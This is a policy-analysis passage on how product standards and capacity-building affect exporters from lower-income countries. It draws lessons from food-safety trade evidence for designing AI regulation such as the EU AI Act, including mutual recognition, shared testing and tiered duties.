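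Canada and Mexico had more success against American rules on labelling meat with its country of origin. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork in December 2015, shortly after arbitrators had capped the two countries' retaliation at about $1 billion a year. Retaliation can't exceed the value of the lost trade. If the Nairobi start-up lost €300,000 a year in EU sales, Kenya could retaliate against €300,000 of European exports a year, which would put little pressure on the EU. The start-up would get no compensation for past losses.

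The TBT and SPS agreements both require governments to take account of developing countries' needs when they write rules, but this special treatment has done little in disputes over food. Argentina relied on it when it challenged the EU's delays in approving genetically modified crops. The panel rejected this claim in 2006, ruling that the EU had to consider Argentina's needs but didn't have to reach any particular result. In the meat-labelling case, the panel ruled that the United States had no duty to seek out developing countries' views. Mexico lost that argument but won its claim of ordinary discrimination.

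Indonesia had the same experience with clove cigarettes. The United States banned them but allowed menthol cigarettes. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, while the menthols were mostly American. Indonesia, a lower-middle-income country at the time, won its discrimination claim in 2012 but lost its claim to special treatment. The United States kept the ban, and the two governments settled in 2014.

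The duty to take account of developing countries' needs may be more useful before a rule is final, when a government can still ask for a longer transition or a simpler procedure. Kenya would have to ask, because under the reasoning in the meat case the EU doesn't have to seek Kenya's views.

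## Does capacity-building close the gap?

If Kenya can't get a foreign rule changed, it can ask for help in meeting it. The SPS and TBT agreements both encourage richer members to give such help. Aid agencies call it capacity-building, and it means training people, equipping laboratories, and advising firms and regulators. People on every side of this debate recommend it, perhaps because it doesn't require anyone to relax a standard. Food exporters have received it for more than twenty years, so there are budgets and evaluations to judge it by.

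In the fixed-cost model, good help lowers *F* or the cost of proving compliance. But donors can equip laboratories that no exporter uses, or train farmers whose buyers then pay the same price as before. The most important measure is how much firms sell afterwards, which programmes seldom record.

### The Standards and Trade Development Facility

The Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), a fund hosted by the WTO, helps developing countries meet food safety, animal health and plant health rules. It has made 277 grants in about two decades, worth US$85 million in all, or roughly $307,000 each (STDF, 2026). In 2025 it received 380 applications and approved 14 grants, about one for every 27 applications.

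Funding for the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF) is unlikely to grow much soon. Project Economics Consulting's *External Evaluation of the Standards and Trade Development Facility* (2024), which the WTO commissioned, puts it at just under $7 million a year. The facility had received about $5.7 million from six donors by mid-2025 (STDF, 2025), and total development aid from rich countries fell by 23% that year.

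With so little money, the fund mostly pays for pilots and hopes that others will expand them. Its best result is ePhyto, a system that lets governments exchange plant health certificates electronically instead of on paper. By the end of 2025, 96 countries were using it. The evaluators found that it saved time and money and reduced fraud, and STDF cites research that puts the savings at up to $200,000 a year for one exporter.

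The evidence on exports is weaker. Between 2019 and 2022, exports of food, plants and animals grew by 26% in the least developed countries that had STDF projects, against 23% in all least developed countries. The evaluators think this suggests the projects contributed to export growth but say they can't establish causation. A gap of three percentage points could easily have another cause, especially if governments with growing exports are also better at applying for grants.

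The evaluators also studied three projects in detail and compared trade in the goods each project targeted with trade in all goods from the same countries.

| Project | Growth in trade, targeted goods, 2019–2022 | Growth in trade, all goods |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit-fly-free zones, Mozambique and South Africa | 88% | 38% |
| Pest reporting, Asia-Pacific | 36% | 19% |
| Animal-health laboratories, Central America | 17.5% | 16.7% |

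The project can't explain most of the impressive growth in the first row. It aimed to map areas free of fruit flies so that importers would accept fruit from them without further treatment. When the evaluators visited in early 2024, the two governments had still not asked importing countries to recognise the areas. The growth therefore came before the step that was supposed to cause it, though cooperation on the project may already have helped trade between the two countries.

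STDF's own monitoring shows that projects rarely measure exports. For 2020 to 2022, STDF counted 32 cases of better implementation or enforcement of food, animal or plant health measures and 21 contributions to changes in legislation, but only three projects reported results on the value of exports.

### Laboratories that lost their accreditation

The Central American project in the table shows what can happen when a donor leaves. Between 2016 and 2022 it helped nine animal-health laboratories in eight countries earn accreditation for tests on diseases of cattle, pigs, shrimp and other animals. Only two of the eight, Honduras and Nicaragua, are lower-income in the sense used here.

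While it was funded, the project beat its targets. Every country gained accreditations, despite the pandemic, limited local measurement services and a lack of accreditation bodies in the region. After the funding ended, some laboratories lost theirs. Trained staff left, ministers changed, and national budgets rarely covered the audits, supplies and equipment laboratories need to stay accredited. Most accreditations remained in place, partly because other donors, including the EU, kept paying for specialised equipment.

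The governments had signed letters promising to maintain the accreditations, so the project dropped a planned study of whether the laboratories could cover their own costs. It spent the money on more accreditations instead. The evaluators suggest that the study might have been worth doing, although it would have meant fewer accreditations.

They also note that the project hardly involved exporters' associations. An exporter who needs a test result to ship shrimp has a reason to lobby for the laboratory's budget, and perhaps to pay a fee. Without such customers, the laboratory depends on funding from a finance ministry that may not understand its purpose. The project could not use export figures to justify that funding either, because it tracked accreditations rather than trade. Its laboratories also helped with the pandemic response, a benefit that export figures would not have included.

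Software can fail in the same way. The Asia-Pacific project gave plant inspectors in eight countries an application for recording pests. The licence fee was a continuing problem, and then the supplier discontinued the product. By then some countries had built their own applications, but others had no working alternative.

### Attendance and influence at Codex

Other programmes aim to change the rules by helping poorer countries join the meetings where experts write them. The FAO and the World Health Organization set up the Codex Trust Fund for this purpose. Lewis, covering the launch for SciDev.Net, described it as a US$40 million fund for the more than 120 low- and middle-income countries that belonged to Codex.

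According to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*, the first fund supported over 2,300 participants between 2004 and 2015 and trained over 1,200 people. These attendance figures don't show whether a delegate from Ghana changed a draft standard, or whether Ghana kept sending delegates once it had to pay for their travel.

A country influences a limit on a food contaminant mostly through evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a committee is considering a limit of 10 ppb for a mould poison in a spice. If all its samples come from countries with dry harvests and 98% pass, the limit looks easy to meet. Without samples, a delegate from a humid country can only say that the limit seems harsh. If the country sends 500 samples and only 70% pass, the committee can see that the limit would shut out about 30% of that country's crop.

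The second fund, which began in 2016, ran 43 projects in 62 countries to strengthen the national committees and laboratories that support delegates. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*, lower- and middle-income countries then became more active in proposing work, presenting national positions and submitting data. These activities are closer to influence, but the claim comes from the organisation that ran the fund, without a count of successful proposals or changed limits.

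The fund relied entirely on donors, and so does much of the science behind the standards. A joint FAO and WHO expert committee, which produced the aflatoxin risk assessment that the World Bank team used, cut its October 2025 meeting to a single subject, arsenic. Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reports that budget constraints also delayed its review of dioxins and a meeting on veterinary drug residues. Even a poor country that has the data and a delegate may therefore have no meeting to attend.

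### Training with and without a buyer in Uganda

The best evidence on why training fails comes from maize farmers in western Uganda. *Market Access and Quality Upgrading* (Bold, Ghisolfi and colleagues, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) reports four linked studies there. In the first, about 71% of the bags that farmers sold were too poor for any grade of the East African maize standard, and roughly a quarter of the weight was dirt or defective grain.

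In the second, the researchers enrolled about 100 farmers and gave a randomly chosen half free help with harvesting, drying and sorting. Waste made up 6.5% of their maize, compared with about a third in the other group. Traders paid both groups the same price. They could see much of the difference by looking into the bag, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why the local market didn't reward clean maize.

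The last two experiments tested what would change that. In one, a Ugandan trading company promised to buy good maize in 12 of 20 villages, chosen at random, at a premium of about 15% over the village price. The company also ran demonstration plots to teach farmers better methods. In the other, 9 of 18 villages in a neighbouring district got the same training but no buyer.

| | Buyer and training | Training only |
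|---|---|---|
| Seasons of follow-up | 4 | 3 |
| Invited farmers who attended the training | Nearly 70% | 78% |
| Price received | Up 11% | No significant change |
| Maize harvested per acre | Up 15% | No significant change |
| Profit per season | Up 36% to 80% | No significant change |

The estimated gain in profit depends on how the family's own work is valued. If family labour costs nothing, profit rose by $63 a season, or 36%, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it costs as much as hired labour, profit rose by $98, or about 80%. The second estimate is larger because families with a buyer hired more workers and did less of the work themselves.

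Only about one farmer in five sold to the company in the first season. By the fourth, 65% did, including many whose maize the company had at first refused. Farmers who kept selling to ordinary traders also seem to have received prices about 6.6% higher, perhaps because the traders now had a competitor.

The farmers who received only training attended more often than the others but changed almost nothing. This was sensible, since the extra work would not have earned them more. If attendance had been the measure of success, the training-only programme would have looked better.

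The company could probably have afforded a higher premium. To get grade 2 maize, it would have to throw away 0.8% of what it bought from the farmers it worked with, but 20.4% of ordinary village maize. If sorting were free, the better maize would be worth nearly 25% more (0.992 / 0.796 = 1.246). This leaves out the wages of the agents who went from farm to farm. Farmers without a buyer don't produce good maize, and buyers don't set up where there is no good maize, so one side has to act before the other does.

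No village in the experiments had a buyer without training, so training may have been necessary even though it wasn't enough. The two trials took place in different districts and covered only 38 villages in total, and the maize went to customers in Kampala, not abroad. McWay, Nchare and Sun (2024), in *Market Access and Quality Upgrading*, reproduced the results from the published data.

### Rwanda's step-by-step programme

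Rwanda tries to support small firms through to certification. Under Zamukana Ubuziranenge ("striving for quality"), which began in 2017, officials compare a firm's practices with the relevant standard, train its staff on what is missing, help it make changes, and check whether it is ready to apply for certification. According to the Rwanda Standards Board's *About Zamukana Ubuziranenge (ZU) Program*, advice, testing and certification have been free for small firms since January 2025, except for those with donor support, which pay a reduced price. The New Times' *Optimism for Rwandan business growth as govt slashes standardisation fees* (2025) instead reports a low fee, capped at 100,000 Rwandan francs (about $70).

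In the model's terms, Rwanda's government pays the cost of proof and part of *F*. By June 2025 the programme had reached about 988 firms and cooperatives, including soap makers, food processors and 116 salons. About 422 firms nationwide held a certificate from the standards board that year, so even if all of them had taken part in the programme, more than half of those it reached would have had no certificate.

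Bai, Bassi and colleagues (2026) linked 12 years of certification records to Rwandan tax and customs data. They compared firms before and after their first certificate with similar firms that never had one. Two years after certification, firms had about 35% more revenue and 30% more employees than the comparison suggests they would otherwise have had. The certified firms didn't find more business customers in Rwanda, but sold about 50% more to each.

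Exports as a share of sales rose by about five percentage points. Certified firms became more likely to sell to other countries in sub-Saharan Africa, but not to Europe, Asia or North America. This is probably because the other members of the East African Community accept Rwanda's product mark, the S-Mark, while European buyers have their own requirements.

The gains came from product certificates. Firms that held only management-system certificates, such as ISO 9001, showed no significant improvement, though the numbers were small. This weakens the case for starting by helping AI firms get ISO/IEC 42001, which also certifies a management system.

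Bai and colleagues call all their results suggestive, because stronger firms may be the ones that seek certificates. Their study also measures the effects of certification, not of the programme. They plan to test the programme by offering it to randomly chosen applicants, and until the results are available nobody will know whether free help produces the same gains.

### What exists for AI

AI capacity-building has no comparable evaluations yet, but more of it is being offered. The closest equivalent to the food institutions is the network of government AI testing institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only lower-income country among them, and joined before it had a dedicated institute. India, which announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, was not a founding member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network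 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Membership has let Kenya contribute to the network's testing. The 2025 tests in Swahili needed people who could tell whether an answer in that language was harmful. This resembles sending samples to Codex, because the richer members couldn't easily have produced the same evidence themselves. But it doesn't give Kenya the means to run its own tests. Britain started its institute with £100 million, more than STDF has granted in its whole history.

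The main UN commitment is the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. It called for help with AI skills, data and computing power, and asked Secretary-General António Guterres to suggest how to pay for it. He proposed a global fund, and in February 2026 said its target was $3 billion. Spread over five years, that would be more than 80 times STDF's annual budget each year, but contributions would be voluntary.

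The table separates money and finished products from promises.

| Offer | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years, including cheap access to chips | Funded, for users in India |
| AI for Development, from Britain, Canada and partners | £80 million, announced in 2023, mainly for research and skills in Africa | Funded |
| Singapore | Free testing software and an AI governance guide for small states | Delivered |
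| Network of testing institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | Operating, but not a source of grants |
| China's action plan of September 2024 | Ten training courses for developing countries by the end of 2025 | Promise of courses, with no sum attached |
| China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI, including for developing countries | Proposed in July 2025 |
| UN global fund for AI | Skills, data and computing power | Target, dependent on voluntary gifts |

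The largest funded offer is the Indian programme that supplied Sarvam's chips. India is a lower-income country spending on itself, so a start-up in Nairobi or Dhaka can't draw on the programme. British and Canadian funding pays mainly for research, which helps exporters only indirectly, by training people they might hire.

Even funded offers can disappear. At the network's launch, the United States said its aid agency, USAID, would put $3.8 million that year towards safe AI in its partner countries. The US government closed USAID the following July.

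Nothing in the table gives an AI firm the kind of help Rwanda gives a soap maker. The Nairobi start-up could use Singapore's software to test its hiring tool, and its staff might win places on a Chinese course. But the start-up would still have to write the technical file for the EU AI Act, pay a representative in Europe and find data on German applicants on its own.

### Which lessons carry over

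The Ugandan result probably transfers best, because it depends more on incentives than on anything specific to maize. If German employers don't prefer a tested hiring tool, or don't trust a test run in Nairobi, teaching the start-up to test will raise its costs without increasing its sales. The Rwandan study supports this, since certificates helped firms sell mainly where governments had agreed to accept them. A trade ministry with a small budget might therefore do better to spend it on finding buyers and getting Kenyan test results recognised than on more courses.

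Running costs matter more for AI testing than for food testing. A laboratory that can measure aflatoxin this year can use largely the same method in ten years, yet Central American governments struggled to keep their laboratories going. AI tests go out of date much faster. In 2020, when researchers published the multiple-choice test that *Global MMLU* later examined, the best model answered about 44% of the questions correctly. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86%, which left little room to tell good models apart. A one-off grant might therefore pay for AI tests that were out of date before the donor evaluated the project.

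Staff losses are likely to be worse too. If a donor trains ten evaluators and 15% leave each year, six remain after three years. If 40% leave each year, only two do. The higher rate seems more realistic for AI than for food chemistry, because a good AI evaluator needs only a computer and an internet connection, not a laboratory, and can earn a foreign salary without moving. The country loses less if the evaluator stays in Nairobi, pays tax there and takes on local clients, but the government's testing unit still loses a staff member.

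The same mobility has advantages, because one team could serve several countries. The Central American laboratories did this by each specialising in certain diseases and sharing knowledge with the others, which was among the project's more durable results. An East African team could test in Swahili for Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda for little more than it would cost to test for one of them. If an international body did the monitoring, as Trager and colleagues propose, each government would need even fewer specialists.

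Shared software like ePhyto also looks well suited to AI, since copying a test costs almost nothing. But a testing unit that relies on a company's donated computing credits or a licensed tool could lose access to them, as the inspectors lost their pest-recording application. Open tools reduce that risk, though someone must still pay to keep them current, and a small country can do little to ensure that.

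The rules may also take effect before capacity-building can help firms meet them. The Central American project took more than six years. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027, a year from now, and a programme started today would at best be choosing its first firms by then.

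## Design choices that could reduce exclusion without weakening safety

Capacity-building helps firms meet an existing rule, but governments can also design the rule so that fewer firms need help. Most proposals for doing this lower either the compliance cost, *F*, or the number of times a firm pays to prove that it complies. Some would reduce safety very little, while others would let careless sellers into the market along with careful ones.

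### One exporter, three assessments

Suppose the Nairobi start-up sells its hiring tool in three countries, each of which requires its own annual assessment. The numbers in this example are invented.

| US$ a year | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 150,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Margin at 40% | 60,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |
| Cost of a separate assessment | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
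| Left after the assessment | 30,000 | 2,000 | −14,000 |

The start-up would stay out of Country C and keep $32,000 a year from the other two. Suppose instead that all three countries accept the same assessment. It costs $36,000 because it is more thorough, and the start-up pays another $2,000 in each country to file the result, for a total of $42,000. The start-up can then afford to sell in all three countries and keeps $66,000. Employers in Country C get another supplier, and every client gets a better-tested tool.

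The benefit depends on how strict the shared assessment is. If the three governments set a stricter standard than any of them had before, and the start-up had to spend another $40,000 a year to meet it, it would keep only $26,000, less than it made with three separate assessments. Either change would barely affect a supplier with a hundred times the sales.

### International standards instead of regional ones

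If countries base their rules on the same international standard, an exporter can prepare once for several markets. *Help or Hindrance?* (Czubala, Shepherd and Wilson, 2009) examined how EU standards for textiles and clothing affected African exports to the EU. Standards that differed from ISO's reduced these exports, while those that matched ISO's were less restrictive. This does not show that the matching standards increased exports.

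Trade agreements provide another test because some name the standards the partners should use. The EU's agreement with Morocco encourages Morocco to adopt EU rules, while its agreement with Mexico refers to international standards. *North-South Standards Harmonization and International Trade* (Disdier, Fontagné and Cadot, 2012) studied 43 agreements between richer and poorer countries, using trade data from 1991 to 2006. The poorer partners were a wider group than lower-income countries. The study estimated that promoting regional standards lowered the poorer partner's exports to richer members by about 23%, while promoting international standards raised them by about 38%. The 2015 journal version also reports the harm from regional standards.

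The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Only six of the agreements promoted regional standards alone. In 1999, just two agreements that promoted international standards covered 12% of the richer countries' imports from poorer ones, so a few large exporters may account for much of the gain.

Disdier and colleagues also found that when a poorer country's agreement with a richer one included common standards, its exports to other poorer countries fell by about 16%, perhaps because its goods became too expensive there. Software may avoid some of this. Once the start-up has adapted its tool for Germany, another copy costs almost nothing to make, so it need not charge more in Kampala. But if Kenya wrote the EU's rules into its own law, firms that sell only in Kenya and Uganda would also have to pay *F*. The World Bank's *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather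 Than a Straitjacket* recommends that low-income countries avoid this by helping exporters meet the foreign standard in full while adapting mandatory rules for the home market.

Regional standards can help firms outside the region when they replace many national ones. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, studied the EU directives that set common requirements for products such as toys and machinery. In their model, a firm pays a fixed cost for each different standard it meets, so a common standard saves it money. But a stricter standard raises the cost of each unit, and they expected this to hurt firms in developing countries more.

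The data cover trade in manufactured goods among 42 countries from 1986 to 2001. On average, each directive raised exports from developed outsiders by 34% and lowered exports from developing outsiders by 16%. The table shows how these effects depended on whether the importing country had to tighten its standard.

| Exporters outside the region | Sales to countries with strict standards already | Sales to countries that had to tighten theirs |
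|---|---|---|
| Developed | Up 57% | Up 27% |
| Developing | Up 5% | Down 22% |

Chen and Mattoo had no direct measure of how strict each country had been, so they treated Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands as the strict group. The 14 developing countries in their data were the largest exporters of manufactured goods outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The poorest exporters may have fared worse.

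The AI Act follows the same approach as those directives, so their effects on trade are probably the closest evidence available. Without the Act, the start-up might eventually have faced different rules on hiring tools in 27 countries. It now faces a single set, though probably a stricter one than most of those countries had before. Chen and Mattoo's results suggest that, for exporters from developing countries, the extra strictness can outweigh the saving from having one set of rules.

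The International Chamber of Commerce suggests that lawmakers could treat conformity with a standard as enough to meet a legal requirement. For AI, any loss of safety would depend on the standard. Accepting ISO/IEC 42001 as full proof of compliance, for example, would weaken the Act, because that standard doesn't require any particular level of accuracy or fairness.

A safer approach would be for countries to agree on definitions and test methods but set their own thresholds. The World Bank points out that much of the benefit of Codex came from shared definitions and methods, such as how to test for salmonella, as well as from the limits themselves. In the earlier hiring example, the tool selected women at 72% of the rate for men. If one country required at least 70% and another at least 80%, a single test would show that the tool passed in the first and failed in the second. The start-up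 would pay for only one test, and neither country would have to lower its threshold.

### Mutual recognition and the countries left out

Governments can also keep different rules and agree to mutual recognition. Under the broad form, a product that is legal in one country can be sold in the other. Under the narrow form, products must still meet the importing country's rules, but that country accepts tests done in the other, so a Canadian laboratory can certify that a machine meets EU requirements. The worked example, with one assessment accepted in three countries, could use the narrow form. Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha (2012), in *Harmonization and mutual recognition*, found that mutual recognition in trade agreements increased trade more than common standards did, and that the narrow form accounted for the difference.

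A mutual recognition agreement helps people and firms from non-member countries only if its terms extend to them. Mattoo gives the example of a Brazilian orange, which can be sold anywhere in the EU once Portugal has admitted it. A Brazilian engineer with a Portuguese licence, however, has to qualify again in other EU countries. The Nairobi start-up would like approval in one member country to let it sell its tool in all of them.

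The rule of origin in a recognition agreement sets out where a product must come from to benefit. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand limited recognition to the members' own products, while its agreements with the United States and Canada also covered goods that entered through a member country. Chen and Mattoo estimate that agreements with restrictive rules of origin lowered exports from countries outside the agreement by 28% for developed countries and 39% for developing ones. They estimate that agreements without such rules raised exports from both groups, and more so for developing countries.

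The size of these effects is uncertain. When Chen and Mattoo allowed for changes over time in the relations between each pair of countries, the average gain to outsiders from open agreements shrank from 118% to 29%, and the average loss from closed ones grew from 38% to 51%. Their main estimate also implies that closed agreements multiplied trade between members more than tenfold, which they attribute to low initial trade. The version published in 2008 reaches the same broad conclusion about rules of origin. But Disdier and colleagues cite a study by Amurgo-Pacheco which found that the EU–US agreement on medicines reduced other countries' exports, although Chen and Mattoo class it as open.

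A restrictive rule of origin would also be arbitrary for AI. The start-up's staff write the tool in Nairobi, the model comes from the United States, and the program might run on computers in Ireland. Officials would have to choose one of these places as its origin. If the EU, Britain and Canada agreed to accept one another's AI tests, they could avoid the problem by requiring only that an approved evaluator had tested the product.

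Article 39 of the AI Act already lets an assessor outside the EU do the work of a notified body if the assessor's country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the EU's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Kenya would first need such an agreement. None of the ten agreements up to 2001 that Chen and Mattoo list includes a lower-income country. The provision would help a Kenyan maker of AI for medical devices more than the hiring start-up, which can do its own assessment.

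Broad recognition weakens safety more than narrow recognition, because firms can choose the least strict rule in the group. Suppose one member requires a hiring tool to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and another has no such requirement. Under broad recognition, a tool that fails the 80% requirement could be sold in both countries. Narrow recognition keeps the stricter rule but makes every country depend on the weakest evaluator. Governments can reduce this risk by retesting a sample of products and suspending evaluators whose results the retests don't confirm.

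When countries harmonise their standards, Mattoo proposes that they start from the less strict rule and tighten it only with credible evidence that it isn't enough. This seems reasonable for hiring tools, whose errors testers can count, but it would be dangerous for models that might help someone build a biological weapon, because the evidence could arrive after the harm. Although the World Bank is otherwise wary of overly strict standards, it argues that when the harm could be serious, countries should take precautions before the evidence is complete.

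### Required outcomes instead of prescribed methods

A rule can state either the result a product must achieve or the method its maker must use. To reduce pollution from cars, for example, a government can limit exhaust emissions or require every car to have a catalytic converter. Under the TBT Agreement, governments must write technical regulations in terms of performance rather than design where appropriate.

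Suppose a rule on human oversight required a certified specialist to review every ranking a hiring tool produced. The start-up's smaller clients couldn't afford a specialist, so they wouldn't buy the tool. A rule about outcomes might instead require reviewers to catch at least nine of every ten errors a tester had planted. The start-up could meet it by redesigning the screen to show why the tool gave each applicant that ranking.

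Where a rule does prescribe a method, accepting other countries' rules as equivalent can provide similar flexibility. Under the TBT Agreement, governments must give "positive consideration" to accepting another country's regulations as equivalent if they are satisfied that those regulations meet their own objectives. The SPS Agreement goes further and requires an importing country to accept a different food safety measure if the exporting country objectively demonstrates that it gives the same protection. Under both agreements, the exporting country's government has to supply the evidence, which is difficult for a country with few laboratories.

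The trade studies mostly count rules or measure how strict they are, so they provide little evidence on whether outcome-based rules exclude fewer exporters. The best evidence is a legal case, the shrimp dispute, in which the United States had to accept other countries' ways of protecting turtles if they worked equally well.

Outcome rules can also be harder for small firms to follow when the outcome is vague, as with the "appropriate" accuracy that the AI Act requires. The EU usually addresses this with a voluntary standard that shows one accepted way to comply. For example, a household appliance maker must ensure that its products don't disrupt other equipment, and it can follow a published European standard or find its own method.

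If standards for the EU AI Act are late or inadequate, the European Commission can write common specifications. A firm may use another method if it can justify that the method is at least equivalent. That would help a firm in Nairobi that has a cheaper way of testing, though writing the justification would take time and might require a European lawyer.

How much safety is lost depends on how well the outcome can be measured. It is much easier for an inspector to check whether a car has a catalytic converter than to measure the emissions of every car on the road. AI safety is harder to measure than exhaust gas. *Position*, by Wasi, Islam and colleagues, notes that a model may behave differently on prompts its certification didn't cover.

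Rules that set outcomes rather than methods suit hiring tools better than frontier models. A regulator can check a shortlist for bias and order changes, but it would be too dangerous to wait and see whether a model helps someone start an epidemic. Rules for frontier developers therefore need to prescribe some methods, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Few firms in lower-income countries develop frontier models, so these requirements would exclude hardly any of them.

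### Duties scaled to risk and placed on the model developer

Regulators can save small firms money by requiring the most expensive proof of compliance only for the most dangerous products. The World Bank suggests, for example, that an environmental agency could require accredited laboratories to test wastewater from high-risk industries but let firms simply declare that they sort their waste properly. The AI Act similarly lets providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance.

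Trade data give some indirect support for scaling duties to the size of the firm. Fernandes and colleagues found that strict pesticide limits pushed smaller exporters out of markets more than larger ones, so lighter paperwork for small firms should keep more of them in. But the study didn't measure how lighter paperwork would affect safety. Headcount is also a poor guide to the harm a software company can do, because ten people can run a tool that ranks a million applicants. Basing duties on the number of people a tool affects would be safer, and a start-up would still have light duties while it had few clients.

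Another way to reduce the burden is to assign each duty to whoever can meet it most cheaply. Suppose 400 firms build products on the same American model, and each spends $25,000 a year testing it for flaws that affect them all, for a total of $10 million. If the developer instead ran the tests once for $500,000 and shared the results, each firm would only have to test what it had added. These figures are invented, but sharing test results would save money whenever many firms use the same model.

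The developer would probably recover the $500,000 through its prices. If it sold $500 million of access a year, prices would rise by 0.1%, and a start-up that spent $30,000 on the model would pay $30 more. In the fixed-cost model, this turns part of *F* into a tiny reduction in the margin, *m*. The start-up pays in proportion to its use, so this cost per unit of use no longer depends on the start-up's size.

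The AI Act already requires model developers to give documents to companies like the start-up, and those documents could include these results. Wasi and colleagues propose a standard, machine-readable format for them. It would record where the training data came from, how much energy the model uses, and at least two measures of fairness, one of them for particular groups of people. If a developer trained a small model to imitate a larger one, the small model's file would link to the larger one's. An auditor could check much of this without seeing the source code.

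Reusing these documents is safe only for risks that don't depend on how a firm uses the model. Even if the American company shows that its model treats men and women equally on a general test, the start-up could make it unfair by instructing it to prefer applicants without career breaks, which would disadvantage many mothers. Regulators should therefore accept the American company's evidence about the model but require the start-up to test the finished tool on German applications.

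A mistake in the developer's tests would also affect all 400 products. The start-up would have no way to find the mistake, yet might be liable for the result if the developer disclaimed responsibility in its contract. This approach would help small firms only if the law made developers legally responsible for the accuracy of their documents. The approach would help less if the model's developer were a small Indian company, which is one reason the thresholds for frontier duties matter.

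### One test report, shared evaluators and more languages

Even without a treaty, regulators and buyers can agree to use the same test report. In the clothing industry, the Better Work programme inspects factories and lets brands share its findings, so each brand doesn't have to send its own auditors. Sharing reports could help exporters sell more as well as save on fees, since the World Bank's survey of exporters linked testing procedures to lower exports.

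TradeMark Africa, an organisation that supports trade in Africa, reports that where it has supported work on standards and food safety, the average time exporters needed to prove compliance fell from seven months in 2017 to four in 2023, and median compliance costs fell by more than half. These are the organisation's own figures, and other changes over those years may explain part of the fall.

Poor countries can share laboratories and still produce acceptable reports. The World Bank advises them to share expensive equipment with their neighbours, though it warns that sending samples abroad can be slow and risky for fresh food. AI products don't spoil, so sharing should work better for them. Suppose an evaluation team costs $1 million a year. Ten Kenyan firms sharing it would each pay $100,000, while 50 firms across East Africa would each pay $20,000.

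The team would also need to be independent. In 94% of low-income countries, the national standards body also takes part in testing, inspection or certification, according to the World Bank. In lower-middle-income countries, this work can provide nearly 40% of the standards body's revenue. A German regulator might reasonably suspect that such a body goes easy on paying customers. A regional evaluator checked by a separate accreditation body would be more convincing.

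Relying on one report reduces safety, because a second test can find faults that the first missed. If each of three independent tests misses 20% of faulty tools, only 0.8% get past all three, whereas 20% get past a single test and reach every market. The real difference is probably smaller, because evaluators often use similar methods and miss the same faults. Governments could require firms to put some of the money they save by testing once into a better test, as in the worked example.

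A report on software also goes out of date when the product changes. If the American company updates its model in March, a report from January may no longer describe the start-up's tool. The report should name the exact version tested and list the changes that require a new test. Retesting after every update would bring back much of the cost, so regulators could ask for a short automatic check after small changes and a full test after large ones.

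A test report that many countries accept must also cover their languages. Open test suites, which anyone can download and run, could do this at low cost. Kenyan developers, for example, could use them to show that their products work well in Swahili. *Global MMLU* provides test questions in 42 languages, but a question about American law isn't useful in Nairobi just because it has been translated, so local experts need to write some of the questions.

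Publishing a test makes cheating easier, since a developer can train a model on the questions. A shared evaluator could keep some questions secret. If a model answered 90% of the public questions correctly but only 70% of equally difficult secret ones, the evaluator would have good reason to distrust the higher score.

### Longer deadlines and tiered requirements

A longer deadline gives exporters time to prepare but doesn't make compliance cheaper. It helps most if the rules become clearer in the meantime or the firm grows. At a 20% margin, the start-up needs about €503,500 a year in EU sales to cover the estimated cost of one system and its quality management, but it sells €300,000. If its sales grew by 30% a year, they would reach €507,000 after two years, so a two-year delay could allow it to stay in the EU market. A firm whose sales didn't grow would still leave, two years later.

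During the delay, people go on using less-tested products. A hiring tool, for example, could lead employers to reject good applicants unfairly for two more years. Regulators could limit the harm by applying the cheapest and most useful duties first, such as requiring firms to tell clients where the tool fails, and by giving small firms longer to set up quality management.

Tiers let a firm start with fewer requirements and add more over time. The EU introduced its limits on vehicle emissions in stages from 1992, and China and India later did the same, though India skipped stage V. Efforts in Kenya to write simpler versions of the GlobalGAP farm standard aim to let growers improve gradually before they seek full certification. These examples show that tiers are practical, but not how many exporters would have failed without them.

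The World Bank recommends that all tiers use the same terms and tests, and that a firm in a higher tier automatically meet the requirements of the lower ones. A start-up's early work would then count towards the full standard. The number of tiers should also stay small, because too many versions of one standard would be as confusing as separate standards.

The main danger is that poorer exporters get stuck in the lower tier. According to Disdier and colleagues, Baldwin warned in 2000 that rich countries could create a two-tier trading system by recognizing one another's standards, with developing countries in the second tier. A lower grade of AI certificate might have the same effect. German employers could treat it as a sign of poor quality and choose a higher-graded supplier, even if the Nairobi tool was just as good. The World Bank suggests that it may be better to use tiers as guidance,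 without issuing certificates for them.

People in poorer countries could also end up with permanently weaker protection. If Kenya adopted a simple standard for AI in hospitals and never revised it, foreign companies might sell their less-tested products there. An expiry date would reduce this risk by forcing the government to raise the standard or explain publicly why it had not. Regulators could also limit what a firm in the lower tier may sell, for example by allowing its hiring tool only where a person reads every application.

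Safety requirements tiered by a country's income make no sense for the most dangerous frontier models, which would threaten people everywhere regardless of where they were developed.

### The choices compared

| Choice | Evidence | Effect on exclusion | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standards | Two trade studies favour them over regional ones | Lower cost of selling in several markets | Low for shared test methods, higher if a vague standard replaces a strict law |
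| Mutual recognition | Several trade studies, which agree on gains for members but not always for outsiders | Helps most when open to products from anywhere, and can do harm when it isn't | Low to moderate for test results, high for the rules themselves |
| Required outcomes and equivalence | Mostly legal cases | Helps firms with cheaper methods, unless the outcome is vague | Low where testers can measure the result, high for frontier risks |
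| Duties scaled to risk and size | Indirect, from small exporters leaving strict markets | Large help for small sellers | Low if based on possible harm, higher if based on staff numbers |
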